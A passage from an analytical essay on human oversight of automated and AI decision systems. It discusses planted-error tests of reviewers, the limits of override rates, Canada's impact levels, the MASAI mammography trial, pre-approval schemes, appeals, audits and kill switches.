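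The Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) is an example of how little an organisation may know about its own reviewers. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, examined more than 100 tools that select taxpayers or tax returns for extra attention (*Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, 2025). The Belastingdienst reported human involvement for more than three-quarters of them and none for almost 15%. The authority told it to find out whether the involvement was meaningful. According to the Belastingdienst's summary, one of the authority's concerns was that meaningful intervention was sometimes absent, or that the Belastingdienst could not yet demonstrate it.

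### Deciding before seeing the output

An employer can reduce anchoring by making reviewers record their own decision before they see the software's. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which calls this cognitive forcing, suggests doing it for several decisions and comparing the answers. A milder version shows the output immediately but makes people think for a while before they answer. According to Sterz and colleagues, research suggests that forced thinking partly counters anchoring, but people like the system less.

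The main advantage of having a reviewer decide before seeing the software's output is that her mistakes stay more independent of the software's. Suppose each gets 10% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 18% of cases and agree on the wrong answer in 1%. If a second, equally accurate person settles the disagreements without seeing either answer, 2.8% of final decisions will be wrong. A reviewer who sees the output first is more likely to repeat its mistakes, so many of the disagreements that would have exposed them disappear.

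The breast-screening readers studied by Taib and colleagues might have benefited from marking cancers before they saw the AI's output. When that output was on the screen, they found fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. If they had already marked those cancers, they would probably have kept at least some of the marks.

But people can also hold on to a wrong first answer. Participants in the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues committed to an answer first and still did much worse than the system alone. Committing first therefore seems most useful when reviewers are about as good as the software, or when somebody else settles disagreements.

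It also removes most of the time saving, since the reviewer has to do the whole task herself. An employer could instead require it for a random tenth of cases. This would give reviewers regular practice, and the employer could count how often they abandoned a correct answer after seeing a wrong output. The EDPS similarly recommends periodic tests of how well operators decide without the system.

### Planting errors and counting catches

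To measure a detection rate, an employer needs outputs that it knows are wrong. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether reviewers notice. The EDPS recommends regular "anomaly injections" and wants organisations to record how quickly and accurately operators respond. A council could run such a test in four steps:

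1. Collect claims that the software really got wrong in the past and for which staff have since established the right answer.
2. Change the names and dates, and put the claims into the normal queue without telling reviewers which they are.
3. Intercept the result, so that no real person receives a letter because a reviewer missed a planted error.
4. Count the planted errors that reviewers corrected.

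The number of errors to plant depends on how precise the answer has to be. If *p* is the detection rate and *m* is the margin of error, the usual formula for 95% confidence is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

For a detection rate near 50% and a margin of ten percentage points, *n* is about 96. Halving the margin to five points quadruples *n* to about 384.

Without planted errors, the council would have to wait for natural ones. Collecting 96 errors would take about 9,600 cases if the software is wrong 1% of the time, and about 96,000 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Somebody would also have to establish the right answer in every case to know which errors the reviewers had missed.

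Ordinary audits are usually far too small to measure reliably how often reviewers catch errors. The EDPS gives the example of sampling 10% of decision logs. If a council makes 10,000 decisions and its software is wrong 1% of the time, such a sample will contain about ten errors. If reviewers caught five of them, the true detection rate could be from about 20% to 80%.

The council can also learn little about individual reviewers from a pooled result. If 12 reviewers share 96 planted errors, each gets eight, so each reviewer's catch rate has a margin of error of about 35 percentage points either way. The council can use the pooled result to judge its arrangements as a whole, but it would be unfair to discipline someone for catching three out of eight.

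Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people tend to find common targets more easily than rare ones. If the council adds one planted error per 100 claims to software that is wrong 1% of the time, it doubles the number of errors its reviewers see. The test may therefore overstate the share of errors that reviewers would catch if none were planted. Planting fewer makes the test more realistic but slower. An office that handles 400 claims a day would need 24 working days to test 96 planted errors at one per 100 claims, and 120 at one per 500. An office that keeps planting errors can continue measuring detection and also keep its reviewers more alert. The EDPS lists planted anomalies as a way to maintain attention.

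When reviewers miss a planted error, managers should find out why. Gaube and colleagues suggest asking whether the relevant information was available, whether the reviewer noticed it, and whether she interpreted it correctly. If so, managers should ask whether she was able to intervene and whether there was anything practical she could have done. For example, if a planted salary error appears only on page 40 of a file, the council should change the screen before it retrains the staff.

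The planted errors measure only detection. To estimate wrong overrides, the council can have a specialist re-examine the real outputs that reviewers rejected, which is a much smaller job than checking every file. Suppose the council estimates a detection rate of 50%, give or take ten percentage points, and a wrong-override rate of 2%. If a missed error and a wrong override do equal harm, and review costs nothing, the break-even error rate is between about 3.2% and 4.8%. The council would therefore need a larger test only if its software's error rate was close to 4%.

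### Why the override rate proves nothing by itself

Organisations often count overrides because their software records them automatically. Suppose three reviewers each check 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong, and each overrides 50.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Wrong overrides | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
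| C | 50 | 5 | 45 | 90 |

All three reviewers override the software in 5% of cases, which equals its error rate. Reviewer A prevents most of the harm, B leaves the total unchanged, and C nearly doubles it. Angelova and colleagues found that successful and unsuccessful bail judges also overrode the algorithm at similar rates.

A very low override rate, such as one output in 1,000, may mean that reviewers are inattentive, that they are afraid of their manager or that the software is excellent. A very high rate may show that the software is poor, and the EDPS advises against putting a system into use if it needs frequent intervention to work properly. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the number of overrides as a starting point for further investigation, which seems right. A sudden fall from 5% to 1% is worth investigating, but a target of 5% would only encourage reviewers to reject outputs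 just to meet it.

### Whether the law should require such tests

An article in The Parliament Magazine argued that the proposed AI Act wrongly assumed human oversight would work. It recommended that the conformity assessment, which a high-risk system must pass before sale, include randomised controlled trials to test whether people can use a system's good advice and correct its bad advice. It also argued that nobody should use a system in its existing form if oversight could not prevent its biases. The article cited an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

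The Act as adopted contains no such requirement. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, describe two ways compliance testing could develop. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has had adequate training and that there is a stop button. Or researchers could observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect errors and override them correctly. A checklist is easy to use, but an organisation can satisfy every item even if its reviewers catch no errors. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify it afterwards as the best one possible.

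Cost is the main objection to measurement. Langer and colleagues point out that measurement takes expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the tests as software and staff change. Small businesses might give up on AI rather than pay. But a planted-error test is much cheaper than a full trial. If a specialist needs an hour to prepare each case and a reviewer needs five minutes to check it, 96 cases take 104 hours. That is a modest expense for a hospital that reads thousands of scans, but an unreasonable one for a company that hires six people a year. In that case, the AI's supplier could run one test with staff from many customers.

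Companies could also game the test. A company that chooses its own planted errors can pick obvious ones, run the test in a quiet week or give the cases to its best reviewers. A regulator could make this harder by having an outside auditor draw the cases from the system's real mistakes and distribute them at random over several months.

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases, perhaps because the documents look too tidy or the dates don't match. They would then score well while missing real errors. A council could check for this by comparing the test result with errors later found through appeals. If reviewers caught 80% of the planted errors but missed most of the errors that claimants complained about, the planted cases were probably too easy or too conspicuous. The comparison is rough, because appeals reveal only the errors that reviewers missed and claimants noticed.

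Testing can also change behaviour in unwanted ways. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. Reviewers who know about planted errors might instead become too suspicious and reject more correct outputs. An employer can discourage both by using the results to improve the process rather than to punish people, and by counting how many correct outputs reviewers reject during the test.

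A more fundamental limit is that nobody can plant an error without knowing the right answer. Langer and colleagues note that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, software transcribes recorded interviews and scores the applicants, making more transcription mistakes when the sound is poor or English is not the applicant's first language. An employer could plant a garbled transcript to see whether the hiring manager listens to the recording, but could not plant a wrongly rejected applicant who would have excelled at the job, because nobody knows who that is. Planted errors also cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody has already thought of.

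Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with measurement, using measurement where the checklist leaves doubt. A checklist can expose arrangements that cannot work, such as a reviewer with no power to override the AI, and an inspector can reject those without an experiment. But regulators should also measure how well oversight works if a missed error could kill someone or make them lose their home.

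A trial before sale can show whether trained people with a reasonable workload can oversee an AI system, but not whether oversight still works two years later in a hospital that has doubled each radiologist's caseload. A legal duty to test would therefore have to cover deployers as well as providers.

### The European draft standard

The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting a standard that could make Article 14's requirements more specific. They originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to Serbia's standards institute, ISS, but oversight now has its own part. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published the draft in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and invited comments until 7 October. If the European Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it will be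 legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

DIN says the draft "is not specific to any particular sector", so it can hardly set one detection rate for both head scans and job applications. It could still require providers to measure detection and wrong overrides in the same way and publish both, which would let a hospital compare products. But the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, while the deployer usually decides how many cases each reviewer handles.

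## Alternatives to one rule for every use

Instead of requiring a human check on every AI decision, lawmakers can require more oversight where the stakes are higher, have people review only the cases most likely to be wrong, make organisations justify a system before using it, or rely on correcting mistakes afterwards. Reviewing selected cases has the best evidence, from the large Swedish breast-screening trial. The case for the other three rests mostly on argument.

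| Design | Whom it protects best | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that rise with the stakes | People facing grave or lasting decisions | Classifying every system | An agency rates its own system too low |
| Review of selected cases | People whose cases look doubtful | Building and testing a way to pick the cases | The software is wrong but shows no doubt |
| Institutional oversight | Everyone a bad system would have affected | Months of testing and debate before use | Approval becomes a formality, and single mistakes stand |
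| Review after the fact | People who object, and later applicants | Staff for appeals and audits | Many people never appeal, and some harm is permanent |

### Canada's four impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers most federal departments that use software to make, or help officials make, decisions about people's legal rights or interests. Before launching a system, a department fills in a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four levels. The table shows the main differences between the levels in the 2023 version.

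| Level | Likely impact | Human role in each decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | None needed | Nobody in particular |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | None needed | Nobody in particular |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | People step in at set points and make the final decision | The department's top official |
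| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | The same as Level III | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The government has since revised the directive, but human involvement still increases with the impact level, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide to the questionnaire, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026). The EDPS likewise recommends that EU institutions use formal and fail-safe oversight for high-risk uses and lighter arrangements for the rest.

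The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision. A Canadian department therefore can't avoid the directive by adding a person, which removes the incentive for token review that Article 22 of the GDPR can create. But the directive's 2023 text doesn't specifically require a department to show that its officers catch the software's errors.

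Departments also grade their own systems, so they can understate the risk. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and a system that scores 51% or more reaches Level III. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score, so a department that knows little about its own software can end up with lighter duties.

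Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, data quality and privacy. A department that scores at least 80% on these can take 15% off its risk score. For example, a system with 92 risk points, or 54% of the maximum, would drop to 46%. That puts it in Level II, where the software may decide alone. But good privacy safeguards don't make a wrong refusal less harmful to the person refused.

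The questions about the decision and its impact are worth at most 60 points, about 36% of the total. So even a system with the most serious possible consequences would stay at Level II unless it also scored about 26 points for other risks, such as those in its data or design.

Some safeguards make it harder to cheat. Departments must publish their results, so outsiders can challenge an implausible answer, and a central office oversees compliance. From Level II upwards, experts normally review the system. But the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows those experts to come from another government body or an outside vendor, and they may not want to upset the department.

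No one seems to have published an audit of how accurately departments grade their own systems or how well they follow the directive. An auditor could test the grading by scoring a random sample of systems without seeing the departments' answers, then comparing the resulting levels with the departments' own.

### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

Canada's levels apply to whole systems, but some of a system's decisions are much more likely to be wrong than others. A council could have its benefits software send only doubtful claims to an official.

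In a hypothetical set of 10,000 decisions, 100 are wrong, and a flag marks 1,000 cases that contain 60 of the errors. In the cases she reviews, the official catches half of the errors and overrides 2% of the correct decisions. The table compares four ways of using her time.

| What she reviews | Errors corrected | Wrong overrides | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
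| The 1,000 flagged cases | 30 | 19 | 89 |
| 1,000 cases chosen at random | 5 | 20 | 115 |
| All 10,000 cases | 50 | 198 | 248 |

She helps with the flagged cases because 6% of them are wrong, which is above her break-even rate of about 3.8%. Only 0.4% of the unflagged cases are wrong, so she would do more harm than good there. In this example, the flag has to put at least 39 of the 100 errors into the 1,000 cases, which requires it to be much better than chance but not excellent.

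The totals treat all mistakes as equally harmful. If the official reviewed everything instead of only the flagged cases, she would correct 20 more errors but add about 179 wrong overrides. Even ignoring the time this takes her, it is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least nine times as much harm as a wrong override. That is more likely for cancer scans than for housing claims.

### The Swedish mammography trial

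The Swedish MASAI trial tested a cautious form of selection, because a radiologist still read every scan. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how a computer randomly assigned women at four sites to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists.

In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, but radiologists first looked at each scan without the marks.

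The radiologists always saw the score, and the researchers wanted it to influence them. The researchers expected low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers. They were trying to make automation bias useful, which is reasonable if the scores are accurate.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on two groups of about 53,000 women each, one screened with AI and one without. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, although they did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The rate of false alarms was almost the same in both.

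Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone. Of the 76 additional cases, 23 were in situ, meaning the cancer had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of those 23 were the most aggressive grade, so finding them early was probably useful.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial used this measure because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer dangerous ones were missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, gave the final result in January 2026, which was 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

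The ratio between the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept at most 20% more interval cancers, so the AI-supported method passed. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the trial hasn't shown that the method reduces interval cancers. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of all the cancers, compared with 73.8% in the other group. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear.

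These results strengthen the case against requiring two human readers for every scan, but they don't strengthen the case for having none. In the AI group, the software both sorted the scans and marked suspicious areas, so the results can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

Other trials found smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which one radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone found about as many as the two radiologists. In a Korean study of screening by a single radiologist, AI support raised the detection rate by 13.8%. The review calculates an average for MASAI and these two studies but advises against using it, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

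### Errors the flag misses

Software that flags only its low-confidence decisions won't flag a mistake it makes with high confidence. In the housing example, nothing about the out-of-date salary figure looks uncertain, so the software probably wouldn't flag the claim. Among the 10,000 decisions, all 40 errors outside the flagged cases would go uncorrected, even if the reviewer were perfect.

MASAI shows how much the remaining radiologist can matter. In an interim analysis by Lång and colleagues, radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group. Of these, 208 were among the 7% of women with the top score. The other 36 were on scans that only one radiologist read, and a programme that left those scans to the software might have missed them. But radiologists had to read about 5,000 scans with the lowest scores, 1 to 7, to find one cancer.

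Earlier studies of the same software give more reason for concern. The software gave its top score to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. Most of the cancers that screening had missed would therefore have had only one reader under the MASAI rules. A second reader would probably have missed many of them too, because only about 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous scan.

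A council can reduce this problem by flagging claims for reasons other than the software's confidence. A rule that flags every claim where the applicant reports no job but the tax record shows a salary would catch the mistake in the housing example.

Officials can also check a random sample of unflagged claims, but they would need a large one. With 40 errors among 9,000 unflagged claims, a sample of 300 would contain 1.3 errors on average and have about a one-in-four chance of containing none. A council that found none could easily conclude that its flag was working.

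### Justifying the system before anyone uses it

An agency can review exactly the right cases and still be using software it should never have bought. Green wants agencies to settle that question first, in two stages:

1. The agency writes a report that justifies using the algorithm and gives evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work.
2. The agency publishes the report and may use the algorithm only after the public or a democratically accountable body has approved it.

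The agency would reject any use that crosses a "red line"; Green's examples include facial recognition by the police. For other uses, it would consider how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness depends on rigorous testing and openness to inspection, with a higher standard when the stakes are higher.

If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can decide mostly or entirely alone. Checking whether an income is below a fixed limit could qualify. If a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, only people should decide. In the mixed cases, people decide by default, and an agency may add software only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

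Green proposes that agencies test human oversight in a laboratory before adopting an algorithm. Members of the public would use the algorithm first, because such experiments are quick and expose common problems. Staff who do the actual job would test it next. The agency would adopt the algorithm only if decisions improved and people could check it as expected, and would continue monitoring afterwards.

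A 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a model for the second stage. It requires city departments to report to the City Council before using surveillance technology, and the council approves or rejects the proposal after a public meeting. State and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they responded, as they already do for many regulations.

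This approach puts more responsibility on the people who choose a system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong face match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Under Green's scheme, the police would have had to defend that figure in public before using the software.

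However, the scheme's default is questionable because an agency needs evidence to let software influence a decision but not to let people continue deciding alone. Most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied made worse decisions than the algorithm, so keeping a purely human process can also do harm. Green rightly answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still improve its decisions in other ways, but the scheme doesn't require it to do so.

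Elected councillors may also approve a bad system because they want the savings or can't judge the evidence. Somebody still has to decide which uses have high enough stakes for this process, since Green intends it only for those above some threshold. Anyone an approved system treats wrongly would need a separate way to appeal.

### What financial regulators want instead

Some financial regulators also doubt that involving a person in each decision is the best safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, had suggested that overall accountability was more important.

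A month later, the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), made a similar argument about software agents in *Agents of change*. Breeden thinks relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic", and suggests that regulators may need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. Members of an advisory group had already raised the problem in February, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

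In a consultation report published that June, the FSB describes as a common misconception about AI the idea that human involvement ensures effective oversight. It also warns that firms may overlook critical problems if nobody is clearly accountable. According to TechInformed, the report recommends that firms define which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval.

One bank in the FSB's report has people approve rules instead of individual decisions. Its systems check more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. A software agent looks for new patterns and proposes rules for detecting them, and the bank's analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and it contributed to a fall of more than 20% in fraud losses. These figures don't measure how much the analysts' approval contributed,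 but the analysts at least have time to approve rules.

Making a senior manager accountable gives that person a reason to look for errors, but it doesn't ensure that anyone finds them. The approach probably suits banks better than most organisations, because regulators already inspect banks and a bank can often repay a customer for its mistake. A job applicant whom software wrongly rejects may never learn of the mistake, and no regulator may be checking how the employer hires.

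### Appeals and audits

An agency can also let the software decide and correct its mistakes later. This saves staff time because people review far fewer cases, but appeals depend on somebody objecting, and most people don't.

Private insurers in the United States run Medicare Advantage plans, mostly for older people. In 2023, patients and their doctors appealed about 12% of these insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance, according to figures published in 2025 by KFF, a health-policy research organisation. The insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80% of the appealed refusals. These refusals didn't necessarily involve AI, but the figures show that many people may accept a decision they could have overturned.

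Suppose 60 of the council's 100 wrong decisions are refusals and 40 are overpayments. If 12% of the people wrongly refused file an appeal and 80% of those win, appeals will correct about six of the 100 errors. The number could be higher, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. As with complaints about content moderation, the council couldn't learn its overall error rate from the appeals it received.

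Some groups also appeal more successfully than others. Avenancio-León and Howard (2022) studied appeals against property-tax assessments in Cook County, Illinois. Black and Hispanic homeowners were less likely than others to appeal and less likely to win if they appealed. When they won, they typically got smaller reductions. An agency that relied on appeals to correct its errors could therefore make them more unequal, even if its software treated everyone alike.

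A random audit doesn't depend on who complains. An audit of 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions would find only about 10 of the 100 errors. But if six of those 10 came from outdated salary figures, the council could search for other claims with the same fault and correct about 60 errors.

This works only if the errors share a cause that the council can search for and the council is willing to reopen old cases. A law that requires audits could therefore also require councils to trace and compensate the people already affected. When the harm is irreversible, as in a fatal crash, an audit can only protect people in future cases.

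### A minimum for every system

A defender of uniform rules can accept these alternatives and still want one modest duty everywhere, which is to make sure somebody can stop any AI system. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, reported in September that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had called for a kill switch for AI. Breeden had earlier raised the possibility of a switch that limits or stops trading across a whole market if faulty AI causes a crash. Computer Weekly also covered this idea in *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

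Requiring a stop control for every use of AI has several advantages over requiring a person to approve every decision. It costs little for most uses. A spam filter, for example, normally has an off switch already. Lawmakers don't have to classify systems or foresee new ones, and an inspector can test the control by using it. A company also has to work out beforehand what will happen when the system stops, which may reveal a dangerous dependence on it.

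Stopping a system early would help most when a fault keeps repeating. Knight Capital's faulty trading software cost it roughly $10 million a minute. If the losses built up evenly, stopping the software after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. But Knight's staff could intervene and still made matters worse, so a useful rule would also require a tested way to stop the system safely.

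A control that shuts down the whole system wouldn't help someone whose housing claim the software wrongly refused, because no council would switch off a system that is right 99% of the time to correct one decision. It also wouldn't help with errors that nobody notices, such as a bias that slightly lowers some applicants' scores for years. A company might even cite the control as evidence that people oversee the decisions.

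Stopping an AI system can itself be dangerous. A patient still needs insulin after the pump's AI switches off, and a bank that turns off its fraud detection exposes its customers to theft. A company that lets people download its AI model also cannot stop the copies they run on their own computers. The duty to stop each copy would have to fall on whoever runs it, including people who intend to misuse it.

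Lawmakers could make the minimum more useful by also requiring a named person responsible for each system and an address for complaints. The housing claimant would then at least know whom to contact. But a company with 30 AI tools would have to name someone for each one, including its spell-checker. And if the law required a person to review each complaint properly, regulators would again have to decide how much review is enough for each use.
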